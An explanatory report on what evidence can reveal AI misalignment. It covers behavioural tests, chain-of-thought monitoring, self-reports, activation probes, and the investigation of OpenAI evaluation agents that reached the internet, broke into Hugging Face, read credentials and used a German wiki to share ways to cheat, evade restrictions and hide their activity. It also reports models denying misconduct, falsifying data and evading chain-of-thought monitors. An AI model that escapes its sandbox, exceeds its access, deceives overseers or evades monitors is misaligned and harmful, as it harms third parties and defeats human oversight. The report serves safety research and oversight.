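Evaluators often switch off safeguards to find the most dangerous things a model can do, so the rates they measure may be much higher than in ordinary use. OpenAI reports that a model's propensity to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym can drop more than 100-fold when it runs with ChatGPT's production harness (the software and tools around the model) and standing instructions. A 100-fold drop would reduce a rate like Sol's 55.4% to about 0.55%. In the same report, OpenAI gives a similar figure for Codex, its coding tool, and describes the experiments as preliminary.

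The lower rate applies to customers using ChatGPT, but it would have been the wrong one for predicting the Hugging Face attack, because those agents ran inside OpenAI without the production setup. A developer therefore needs a rate for each setting in which it runs the model, including its own test environments.

An evaluator cannot measure the effect of production conditions on one model and apply the result to every model. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with and without a policy telling them when to ask the user for confirmation. The policy cut Sol's rate of misaligned outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, but Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%.

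### What behavioural evidence can verify

In a May 2026 position paper, *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu argue that better tests cannot solve the deepest of these problems. They examine 21 laws, guidelines and other governance instruments, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB-53, and argue that many of them call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives or won't escape human control. Behavioural tests observe only outputs, so they can't distinguish a model that conceals a hidden objective throughout testing from one that has none. Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproducibly check it under comparable conditions, or if what was observed doesn't support the claim.

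They accept behavioural tests as sufficient for showing that a model has a capability, or for bounding its bias and robustness, but they object to using these tests to claim that something is absent.

The argument is sound if the model hides its objective perfectly. A clean record is then equally probable with and without the hidden objective, so its likelihood ratio is 1, however many runs there are. But the argument weakens quickly if the concealment is imperfect. A model that reveals its objective in 1% of runs would pass 300 runs only about 5% of the time, so a clean record would cut the odds of such a model roughly 20-fold. A model that reveals it once in 10,000 runs would pass 97% of the time, so a clean record would be almost no evidence against it. Behavioural tests can therefore provide evidence against a badly hidden objective, but the strength of that evidence depends on how well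 the model hides it, which the tests can't measure.

Defenders of behavioural tests can reply that the tests produce the most reproducible evidence available. An outsider can rerun a scenario with ordinary access to the model, but reading its activations requires access that developers rarely give. UK AISI showed the value of outside testing when it wrote its own test and found misconduct where the developer's test had found none. By the first half of Seth and Sankarapu's definition of fragility, behavioural findings are less fragile than the internal evidence they want to add.

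The reply is right about chance and about a developer's mistakes. It doesn't answer the objection about concealment, since a model that recognises a test will recognise it again when somebody else runs it. Reproducibility is also weaker in practice than in principle. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. METR's evaluation of Sol depended on special access from OpenAI, which also had to approve the published account, though METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions.

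Another defence is that today's models conceal badly. METR finds Sol's overt cheating mildly reassuring, because a developer that catches and reports this much would probably also catch something worse. But METR says it could become more worried about models that show far fewer bad tendencies, since they might have learned to evade detection. Fable 5.2's results are already hard to interpret for this reason, because it almost never cheated in most of peralice's environments but was sensitive to one line about a benchmark.

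Seth and Sankarapu say they would substantially revise their view if, within two or three years, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release using behavioural methods alone. There is some evidence that behavioural tests can predict how a model behaves in use. OpenAI built tests from failures it had seen in its long-running agents and found that improving performance on them led to safer behaviour in production. But OpenAI had already observed those failures, so the result is only weak evidence that such tests would catch an objective that has never shown in a model's behaviour.

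As a remedy, Seth and Sankarapu propose adding three kinds of internal evidence: a probe, an experiment that disables parts of the network to see whether the behaviour changes, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internal workings, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider it unclear whether current methods of this kind are good enough for the failures that behavioural tests handle poorly. Seth and Sankarapu concede that any single technique may mislead, so they rely on agreement among the three. But in their proposed pilot, an outside verifier would reproduce all three results using the developer's published code, and a mistake in that code could make the results agree for the wrong reason.

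## What a model says and what its activations show

An overseer can't tell whether a model has a well-hidden objective without evidence about why it acts as it does. The model may state its reasons in its chain of thought or admit them when asked, and its activations may contain signs of reasons it never states.

### Why reasoning text can reveal a plan

Developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct final answers. If nobody grades the chain of thought, training puts little pressure on it to look good. It may then contain things that the model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to cheat. A monitor, usually another language model, reads the chain of thought and flags suspicious passages.

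Korbak and colleagues argue that a model has to write down its reasoning on hard tasks. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, in which information passes from earlier layers to later ones as the model produces each token. A result computed in a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it out as text and then reads it. Any long enough chain of reasoning therefore has to pass through the text, which acts as working memory. On easier tasks, a model could reason without writing, but it often writes its reasoning down anyway.

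A clean chain of thought is stronger evidence against misconduct when the misconduct would be hard to carry out. If sabotage takes long planning, a model will struggle to do it without writing down something relevant. But even on hard tasks, a model might write out the harmless part of its reasoning and leave out the incriminating part.

Korbak and colleagues called this opportunity fragile in 2025 because ordinary changes in how developers build models could remove it:

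- More reinforcement learning rewards whatever text leads to correct answers, so the text may drift away from readable English.
- A developer may grade the reasoning directly, perhaps to make it shorter or less offensive, and the text may then reflect the model's decisions less accurately.
- Rewards for good-looking answers can change the reasoning too, because the same weights produce both. Using a monitor to find and close loopholes in training may have a similar effect over several generations of models, since the loopholes it misses stay open.
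- New architectures may let a model reason at length in its activations without writing anything.

Overseers outside the developer may also see less than the full text of a model's reasoning. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, point out that a provider's summary can drop the hedging and backtracking that a monitor needs and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. Sometimes outsiders see none of the reasoning. Apollo Research had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, so it compared Astra's evaluation awareness with that of the older GPT-5.5.

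### Faithfulness and monitorability

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the model's answer. It is monitorable if a particular monitor can use it to detect a behaviour of interest in new cases more accurately than a simple baseline can. Researchers have often treated tests of faithfulness as a stand-in for monitorability. In two experiments, Li and colleagues found evidence for one without the other.

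In one experiment, an open-weight model called DeepSeek-14B looked for security flaws in code. Measurements of its activations gave some evidence that the steps in its written reasoning influenced its answers. A jury of three OpenAI models then judged whether each analysis was correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury could see the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and the right answer, but it chose the right label for 42% of the analyses, less than the 53% it would have scored by calling every analysis correct.

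In one case, the model claimed that null characters embedded in a piece of text would make a program reserve too little memory and overflow. The jury accepted this claim, which is wrong because the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character. Across the three models in the experiment, the jury labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. With a stricter rubric, it labelled almost no analyses as correct. A human expert with the same material agreed moderately well with the original human labels, so the material contained enough information to judge the analyses.

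The jury was judging technical quality, so its scores don't carry over directly to monitoring for misconduct. But a developer whose monitor misses something should consider that the monitor may have read the reasoning poorly, even if the reasoning itself was fine.

The other experiment gave DeepSeek-14B factual questions, sometimes with a note that an expert endorsed a particular wrong answer. On 48 questions, the model answered correctly without the note and switched to the expert's wrong answer with it. A monitor looked at 11 cases with a changed answer and 11 without, and classified all 22 correctly. However, the monitor had access to the correct answers, so comparing them with the model's answers would have worked just as well, and the reasoning text added nothing measurable.

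Li and colleagues then tried seven times to find a specific place in the network where the expert's endorsement affected the answer. They copied activations from runs without the note into runs with it and checked whether the correct answer came back. None of the attempts found one. Most of the model's reasoning texts (73%) mentioned the endorsement, but this doesn't establish how the endorsement affected the answer.

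An overseer who only wants to catch misconduct doesn't need an agent's chain of thought to be faithful. If the agent writes that it is breaking into a server, a monitor can flag the run whether or not the text gives the true reason. Faithfulness matters when the overseer wants to explain the misconduct. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack used the agents' chains of thought to decide whether the agents were seeking answers or trying to learn about the scorer, and that inference works only if the written motive was the real one.

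Li and colleagues propose that anyone making a claim about reasoning text should list each step the claim depends on (computation to text, text to answer, and both to the monitor's verdict) and mark each as supported, unsupported or assumed. By that standard, their second experiment supports using the monitor to flag swayed answers in similar cases, but it doesn't support showing a student the model's reasoning as an account of how it reached its answer.

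### GPT-6 Astra's reasoning

Korbak and colleagues had asked developers to publish monitorability results with their models, and OpenAI did so for Astra in September 2026. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol read records of Astra's work and answered questions about them, such as whether a planted hint had influenced an answer or whether Astra had tried to cheat. When Sol could see only the chain of thought, it generally did worse on Astra's records than on its own.

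Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less. Its chains of thought were shorter, more often empty or nearly empty, and often lacked the evidence the monitor needed. The gap mostly closed where Astra reasoned for longer, but not everywhere. In a test that added a patient's opinion to health questions, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a rationale that seemed unrelated to the opinion. In a coding test, Astra tended to describe a forbidden workaround as normal tidying of the code, while Sol more openly described bypassing the rule.

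A monitor that saw only actions and outputs did better on Astra than on Sol. This was partly a real improvement, because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged the hints it had used, but it was also partly because Astra hid confidential figures more clumsily in one sabotage test. A monitor that saw both reasoning and actions, as OpenAI's production system does, generally did worse on Astra than on Sol.

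Astra is also much better at controlling what its chain of thought looks like. OpenAI gave models a problem along with an instruction about the reasoning text, such as avoiding certain words or alternating upper and lower case. Among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9%, Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. In March 2026, before Astra, OpenAI thought this ability was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring for the time being. A model that can't follow such instructions probably can't conceal a plan either, so the low scores of the other models are somewhat reassuring. Astra's higher score weakens that reassurance, although it doesn't show that Astra can conceal a plan.

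OpenAI does not know the cause. It is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning text, and quite confident that changes to the model's architecture aren't responsible. If it is right, two of the four dangers that Korbak and colleagues listed are not the explanation. OpenAI found that control over the reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, along with the ability to do tasks without writing any reasoning. UK AISI's tests suggest that the length of task Astra can manage without a chain of thought may have grown about tenfold. Growth in this ability matters more than the alternating capitals, because it means a model has to write down its reasoning for fewer tasks.

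OpenAI's Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times. Even if OpenAI is right about the architecture, its choice may influence other companies. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra's reasoning than about a precedent that could lead to models whose reasoning nobody can read. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

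When OpenAI told Astra to carry out sabotage and hide it, Astra evaded chain-of-thought-only monitors much more often than Sol did. A monitor that saw the full run and was tuned to miss as few cases as possible caught nearly all of them. The production system was less reliable and sometimes gave a case too low a priority to page the security team. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed for a task inside innocent-looking text, which suggests that most of the danger comes from misconduct simple enough to carry out without written reasoning.

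Korbak and colleagues had suggested that a developer might return to an earlier version of a model if monitorability fell during training. OpenAI released Astra on the grounds that it had behaved better than Sol in the company's alignment tests. That reasoning has a weakness, because evaluators rely partly on the chain of thought to tell whether a model is behaving well only because it has recognised a test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release, acknowledges the need for auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought. The system card lists confessions and activation monitoring as possibilities.

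### Asking the model

Self-reports are easy to collect. The overseer asks the model whether it cheated, or what it is trying to achieve, and a grader sorts the answers into admissions and denials. But a denial usually benefits the model. Training tends to reward answers that people like, and a model with a hidden objective would serve that objective by denying it.

Suppose a well-behaved model denies misconduct 99% of the time and a misbehaving one denies it 90% of the time (both figures are invented). A denial then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 divided by 0.99, or about 0.91, and hardly changes the odds that the model misbehaved. An admission has a likelihood ratio of 10. Admissions are therefore useful evidence even if they are rare, but only if well-behaved models seldom make false ones.

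In practice, models can persist in their denials. In Apollo Research's simulated welfare study, Astra sometimes repeated false claims when a human asked follow-up questions, or withheld corrections to data it had falsified. Training can also make denials more common without removing the behaviour being denied. *AuditBench* (2026) describes models each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty. Training these models not to confess made them confess less often, although each still had its hidden behaviour.

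Models also make false confessions. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) includes a control model in which researchers had planted no hidden behaviour. When asked about its goals, it gave a specific, sinister-sounding confession about maximising engagement and collecting data, and the details largely followed the wording of the question. An investigator who asks leading questions could easily mistake such an answer for evidence of hidden behaviour.

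A model may also be more or less forthcoming by accident. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model 20 times on a number puzzle, rewarding only correct solutions. The model had already learned to report its failures, and before this training it admitted about 68% of them. Afterwards, the 20 versions solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles but admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. Even changing only how the computer grouped its calculations, which alters rounding errors, made the admission rate vary between 19% and 85%.

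The instability also affects behaviours other than admissions. A harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question", appeared in between 0% and 90% of responses when training gave no rule for using it. When the researchers tied the phrase to an explicit marker in the prompt, 19 of the 20 versions followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. These behaviours probably drift because the reward neither requires nor forbids them. Feng and colleagues reduced the drift in admissions by penalising the model for moving away from its original responses after a failure, though this made the small models somewhat worse at solving puzzles.

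Most of these models had about a billion parameters, and in the larger ones that Feng and colleagues tried, problem-solving ability varied more as well. Still, an overseer who measures how often one version of a model admits its failures shouldn't assume that a retrained version will admit them as often, even if both score equally on every benchmark.

### Training a model to report honestly

One remedy is to reward honesty directly. In OpenAI's work on confessions, as *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes it, a model gives its main answer and then a separate confession. Training rewards the confession for honesty, regardless of how well the model did on the task, so a model that cheated does not lose task reward by admitting it. The method missed few cases of misbehaviour in OpenAI's tests. In a related experiment, other researchers trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple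 questions. The models then also admitted to hidden objectives, which the training had not covered.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) leaves the assistant's role largely as it was and adds an observer, a separate role within the same model that answers questions about the assistant in the third person. The observer uses the same weights and can draw on the computation behind the assistant's response. Training rewards it only for accuracy.

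The observer first learns to predict facts about the assistant's next response and to explain earlier responses. To train it to explain, the researchers give the assistant a secret instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and the observer has to infer the instruction from the response. The observer then moves on to harder questions, such as how the assistant would respond if one detail of the prompt changed. The researchers check these answers against what the assistant does in repeated samples. In between, they train the model to keep the assistant's behaviour close to the original.

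They tested the observer on five kinds of problem outside its training, including flattery, lying under pressure and cheating on coding tasks. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that a method gives a higher suspicion score to a random case with the behaviour than to a random case without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
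| Observer | 0.907 |
| Assistant trained for general honesty | 0.864 |
| More capable outside model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle, a model that describes activations in words | 0.796 |
| Follow-up question to the untrained assistant | 0.776 |

The hit rate depends on the score above which an overseer chooses to raise an alarm, so an AUROC alone does not determine it. If the scores for harmful and harmless cases formed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.907 would give a hit rate of about 32% at a false-alarm rate of 1%, while 0.828 would give about 16%. The observer would catch about twice as much misconduct for the same number of false alarms. But if one run in 1,000 contained misconduct, only about 3% of the observer's alarms would be real, so people or another channel would have to check them.

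The comparison also favours the observer because the assistant answered without a chain of thought, so the outside monitor had no reasoning to read. The researchers did not compare the observer with chain-of-thought monitoring. When the observer and a large outside model both reasoned before giving a probability, they scored almost the same (0.823 and 0.822). The experiment covers a single model, and its test of cheating has only 40 cases. None of the tests involves a model trained to pursue a hidden objective, which is the case where a good self-report would be most valuable.

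The researchers argue that the observer benefits from access to the assistant's internals, because two larger models with the same training scored only 0.684 and 0.647. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, since an outside monitor without that training reached 0.828. The training also appears to have made the assistant easier to question, since asking it a follow-up question scored 0.892 after the training, up from 0.776.

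Because the observer and the assistant share weights, a fault in one may spread to the other. The researchers advise against training the assistant on the observer's reports, because this could teach the assistant to evade the observer.

### How a probe works

A probe skips the model's words and looks for a property in its activations. To build one, researchers collect examples with and without the property, run them through the model, and record the activations at some layer as a list of numbers, h. They then fit a weight for each number, w, and a constant, b, so that the formula

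p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

gives a probability near 1 for examples with the property and near 0 for the rest. Here w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far a given example lies along it. To score the probe, the researchers apply it to examples they left out of the fitting, often using the same AUROC measure.

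Li and colleagues built three probes of this kind for their security experiment. They fed DeepSeek-14B its own earlier reasoning from 200 tasks and averaged the activations over the first 256 tokens of each text. The probes predicted whether the text identified a vulnerability, traced the flow of data, or assessed whether an attacker could exploit the flaw. Their scores ranged from 0.84 to 0.98.

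A classifier that saw only the text did about as well as these probes. The probes also showed no greater advantage when the model was rereading its own reasoning than when it was reading another model's analysis. In this experiment, then, a probe could succeed just by picking up what the model was reading. This is one case in which internal monitoring partly recovers evidence already in the text. A developer who wants a probe to add something to a text monitor should test it on cases where the text contains no evidence of what the probe is meant to detect.

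To find out whether the model uses the information that a probe detects, researchers have to intervene. Li and colleagues took the direction from one probe and replaced each activation's position along it with the average position, m. If w has length 1, the altered activations are:

h′ = h + (m − w·h)w

This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for five random directions. The model also stopped identifying a flaw in 13 of the 27 cases where it had previously identified one. These effects are at the edge of statistical significance, so they provide only modest evidence that the direction affects the answer.

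### Why a probe can mislead

A probe can score well on held-out examples and then fail in use, because the held-out examples usually come from the same source as the training examples. Suppose a team trains a deception probe on a model that was instructed to lie about simple facts in half the cases. The probe may learn to recognise the instruction to lie. It will then score well on the held-out cases, which contain the same instruction, but it may miss the deception when an agent misleads its user without being told to.

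Retraining the model can also change its activations enough to make an old probe inaccurate. A probe's alarm threshold may suit short test questions but not long runs. If a probe raises a false alarm on one harmless passage in 1,000, a run of 1,000 harmless passages has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. The transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation were often millions of tokens long, so a probe on such runs would need a far lower false-alarm rate.

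When a probe fires, it may have detected the right concept in a harmless context. A model might represent deception because it is deceiving someone, or because it is writing a crime story, reviewing a suspicious invoice, or considering a lie and rejecting it. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers, mostly between 2016 and 2019, used probes to build a rich catalogue of the information in models' activations. They say it is still important to consider what conclusions the presence of information can support.

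An overseer can ask activation oracles open questions, so it doesn't need a separate probe for every property. But the oracles can recover only what is encoded in the activations they receive, and they can make up plausible descriptions. In the observer study they scored 0.796, lower than the outside model that only read the transcript. Direct access to a model's internals therefore doesn't guarantee better evidence than its text.

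### Can internal evidence persuade anyone?

The best argument for using internal evidence despite these problems is that a model may be staging its behaviour. *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) makes this argument and calls for developers to design models so that auditors can trace decisions to parts of the network and test those parts by intervening on them.

If a model hides its objective perfectly, more clean test runs add no evidence, but even a mediocre probe of its activations can. A probe with a hit rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 10% has a likelihood ratio of 3 when it fires. Those rates would have to hold for a model that conceals its objective, though, and researchers have measured probes mainly on other things. Sengupta and colleagues concede that the methods take a great deal of expert work, don't yet scale to the largest models, and may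 produce compelling explanations that fail under scrutiny. They also cite research suggesting that several internal explanations can fit the same behaviour.

Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* raises a different problem: people may not act on evidence from a model's internals. Suppose a tool that reads those internals indicates that an action the model proposes would have terrible consequences, and that this is unlikely to be an accident. Redwood doubts that people will take a costly step such as withdrawing the model if they can't see how the action would do harm, even after someone explains it. It expects them to hold back even if the tool has strong theoretical and experimental support. They would be just as reluctant to act on a suspicious reading from a deception probe.

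Redwood offers no data for this prediction about people, but it seems right for now. One reader replied that interpretability researchers could take it as a challenge to explain their findings better. People also act on technical evidence they can't check, as when a patient without symptoms agrees to surgery because of a scan. But doctors have followed many patients after such scans and know how often the scans are right. Nobody has a comparable record for deception probes, so a sceptical executive would have good reason to hesitate.

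Redwood still sees several uses for internal evidence. One is to help investigators find a situation in which the model does something obviously bad, which they could then show to others. The Anthropic experiment that suppressed a signal of evaluation awareness worked somewhat like this. The intervention relied on activations, but it produced behaviour that anyone can read in a transcript. Redwood cautions against pushing such searches too hard, because with enough effort investigators could probably make any model look misaligned.

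Internal evidence might also help determine why a model did something it is known to have done, for example whether it sabotaged research because it is dangerously misaligned. It could also justify less drastic responses. A developer's staff might restrict a model's permissions or review more of its work based on a probe they trust, without having to convince anyone else.

Finally, Redwood suggests that developers could commit in advance, perhaps by a legally binding contract, to act if a detector finds misalignment. They would have to agree on how strong a reading should trigger action. They could estimate the false-alarm rate from ordinary traffic, almost all of which is presumably harmless, but they would have to estimate the hit rate mostly from models that researchers have built to conceal an objective.

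## Reports from outside the developer, and the Hugging Face case

A developer stores its agents' logs, runs the tests and holds the activations, so a single fault or intruder inside the company can weaken all this evidence. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets in the company's cloud storage, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not describe any use of those credentials, but an intruder that holds them might be able to interfere with the tool's alerts. By then the agents could no longer reach Hugging Face, which had cut off their access on 13 July and was investigating with its own records.

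### Who reports, and what they miss

Victims see the damage an agent does, users see what it did with their files, and other companies see the traffic that reaches their servers. Researchers can search the public web for traces of the agent's activity. A developer's staff know what their colleagues noticed and decided, which no agent's transcript contains.

None of these people sees the whole event. A victim, for example, can have a detailed record of an attack without knowing whose agent carried it out. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face's forensic analysis counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. But the forensic software company ElcomSoft notes that when Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it did not know which model was driving the agent or who was operating it.

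Outside reports also tend to come late, because somebody usually has to suffer harm or find the traces by chance first. Hugging Face was quick, publishing its report three days after it shut the agents out. Many victims would never have noticed. Reuters lists other sites that agents allegedly used to exchange messages, including a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher set up in 2008 and a 20-year-old hobby site about text editors. The owners did not answer Reuters' questions.

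Reports therefore depend on how closely the victims were watching as well as how often agents misbehave. If outsiders had a 10% chance (an invented figure) of noticing each escape, independently of the others, five escapes would produce no reports 59% of the time. Publicity also affects the number of reports. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Companies had a new reason to look for such events and disclose them, though the events were probably no more common in those weeks.

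Many of the people who know about an incident have reasons to keep quiet. A developer risks lawsuits and regulation, and its staff risk their jobs. US congressman Suhas Subramanyam told the New York Times, in an article that The Indian Express republished, that he believed the attack was unprecedented but couldn't know, because companies report such incidents voluntarily. Courts and prosecutors can force disclosure, but only once they know that something has happened. In August, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents.

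### Who saw what, and when

The agents' message board was on Artifactory, a server that OpenAI had set up for agents to fetch software packages. Agents also used the server to get onto the internet, which OpenAI had meant to prevent. The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's technical report. Wijk and colleagues relay the date Hugging Face cut off access.

| Date (2026) | Who | What they saw | What they did |
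|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team | An agent using a message board, and agents on the internet without permission | OpenAI reports no response |
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff | An alert about network scanning, which they traced to agents using Artifactory as a message board and a route through the network | Advised that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI's incident responders | Signs that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory | Took the server offline and revoked credentials; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
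| 13 July | Hugging Face | An intruder in its production systems | Cut off the intruder's access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An autonomous agent, with no known operator | Disclosed the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI | Hugging Face's disclosure | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
| 19 July | OpenAI | An alert about unusual activity by accounts linked to Artifactory | Began stopping the evaluation, without yet connecting it to Hugging Face |
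| 20 July | Both companies | The same credentials, storage account and OpenAI hostname in their investigations | Connected the two investigations |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Evidence that its models were responsible | Disclosed this publicly |

OpenAI's agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, nine days before OpenAI connected them to the attack. On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI might also be a victim.

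The alert of 19 July was partly luck. Agents triggered it by attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, activity that OpenAI says did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, they would not have triggered that alert. Hugging Face might still have traced the attack, since its investigation found an OpenAI hostname, but nobody knows how long that would have taken.

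In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. This fits the alert two days earlier, but a reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI had caught the attack on Hugging Face as it happened. OpenAI's technical report in August clarified the order of events. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, contrasts that report with Hugging Face's account of 29 July. Hugging Face had included lines of code and evidence from its systems, whereas OpenAI's report was almost entirely prose and left out the prompt OpenAI had given the agents.

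### Why the match was strong evidence

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders searched files that the agents had kept in a storage account at another company, which OpenAI does not name. They found Hugging Face credentials there and contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. Hugging Face also reported that its investigation had turned up the same storage account and the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

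The two companies had collected this evidence separately. Hugging Face replaced the credentials before OpenAI asked about them, so OpenAI's question could not have influenced that finding. The details were also specific, and an unrelated intruder would be very unlikely to leave the hostname of one of OpenAI's internal servers in Hugging Face's records. If both companies had only noticed AI agents behaving strangely in July, the agreement would have meant little, because many companies run agents.

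A detail like this can greatly change an estimate. Suppose OpenAI's responders had at first put the chance of a connection at 1%, and that the hostname would turn up in half of all cases where OpenAI's agents were responsible and in one in 100,000 where they were not. The likelihood ratio is then 50,000, which raises the 1% to about 99.8%. These numbers are invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. If a coincidence were a hundred times more likely, the result would still be about 83%.

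Two of the three matches could have a single cause, so the three do not count as independent pieces of evidence. OpenAI found the credentials inside the storage account, and the login for that account had leaked onto a public website. A stranger could have found the login, read the stored credentials and used both. OpenAI says only that the credentials made it possible that both companies were investigating the same incident. The hostname match is harder to explain this way, unless somebody was trying to frame OpenAI.

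Hugging Face says it cut off access on 13 July, and Wijk and colleagues later found that the agents' transcripts show them losing access at that time. The agents' runs produced these transcripts before Hugging Face had published anything, so the agreement can't be the result of copying. The published description of the match on 20 July comes from OpenAI, but a company has little to gain by falsely blaming itself for a break-in.

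### Signals that people saw and did not act on

On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff understood much of what was happening. They may have let the run continue because agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe things, though OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. By early July, OpenAI's staff had seen the message board, the unauthorised internet access and the compromised server.

Their finding also doesn't seem to have been widely shared. OpenAI says that when it rebuilt the server on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response weren't aware of the message board or of how significant the agents' communication was. The on-call staff had identified the board more than a week earlier. Agents were back on the internet early on 8 July and had started a new board by that afternoon. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

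The staff would have learned little from an additional detector on 27 June. A channel's hit rate includes alerts that nobody acts on, so it can overstate the protection the channel provides. If a monitor flags 90% of dangerous runs and staff stop half of the flagged ones, the company stops 45% of dangerous runs. A perfect monitor would raise this to only 50%, whereas persuading staff to stop 80% of flagged runs would raise it to 72%. An independent report could still have helped if it had changed the staff's judgement. Somebody who knew about both the sighting in May and the alert in June would have seen that the problem had lasted at least a month and wasn't confined to one evaluation.

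OpenAI estimates that the chain-of-thought monitoring it has since deployed would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because the agents got onto the internet just over three days before they first obtained Hugging Face's internal data. But OpenAI expanded this monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look for, and a monitor will usually do better on the case that prompted it than on the next one. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their remit did not include confirming its claims.

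The estimate also covers when the page would have gone out, not how the person who received it would have responded. OpenAI now expects the teams it pages to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. In June, staff let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to establish that the alert was false, and this change may matter as much as the better monitor.

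### The German wiki

In late August, the researchers Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd searched the internet for unauthorised agent activity and found traces of another swarm of agents. Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that the pair found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. The agents had used the site to share ways to cheat on tasks, get around restrictions and hide what they were doing.

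Willison, a programmer and blogger, gives this timeline. Agents began posting lists of links on 24 May. A moderator noticed the lists on 2 June and deleted them as spam. Activity surged on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits over the next week. On 19 June, agents detected that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and made backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ". The edits stopped on 22 June, apart from a final burst in early July. The moderator therefore had the evidence three months before anyone explained it publicly, but had no reason to think it was anything other than spam.

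The researchers linked the agents to OpenAI for several reasons. About half of the agents used names that suggested a connection, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Much of the traffic came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. OpenAI employees also visited the site repeatedly after the episode. TechSpot also cites requests from ChatGPT's page-fetching tool, but notes that nobody had independently confirmed the link.

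Each of these clues is weaker than the hostname in the Hugging Face case. An agent can call itself anything, and Azure has many customers. OpenAI's employees might visit a wiki full of another company's agents out of curiosity. The clues are more persuasive together, because an innocent explanation for one doesn't explain the others. Still, the researchers had no transcripts from the developer to compare with the edits. *Incident 1668*, in the AI Incident Database's public catalogue of AI failures, describes the agents only as "apparently linked" to OpenAI.

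Much press coverage followed, most of it based on the same investigation. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 names, which adds detail to the researchers' findings but is not a separate discovery.

The main new information came from insiders. Two people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter that the agents were OpenAI's, and that company officials had learned of the episode weeks earlier but kept it quiet. Four people said that colleagues, including legal advisers, resisted attempts to widen the company's investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation. It also said that the activity in Germany was unrelated to Hugging Face, which sounds more like an argument about what belonged in its report than a denial that the agents were its own. Staff can reveal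 decisions that leave no trace on a website, but readers can't tell whether these anonymous sources saw the events themselves or heard about them from one another.

The wiki also didn't show what the agents were supposed to be doing, and only the developer's records could establish that. Ars Technica thought they were probably in a test of hacking ability. But one of the backup pages concerned construction wages, which suggests a test of looking up facts. If so, Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London may be right to suggest that such behaviour is not confined to cybersecurity tests.

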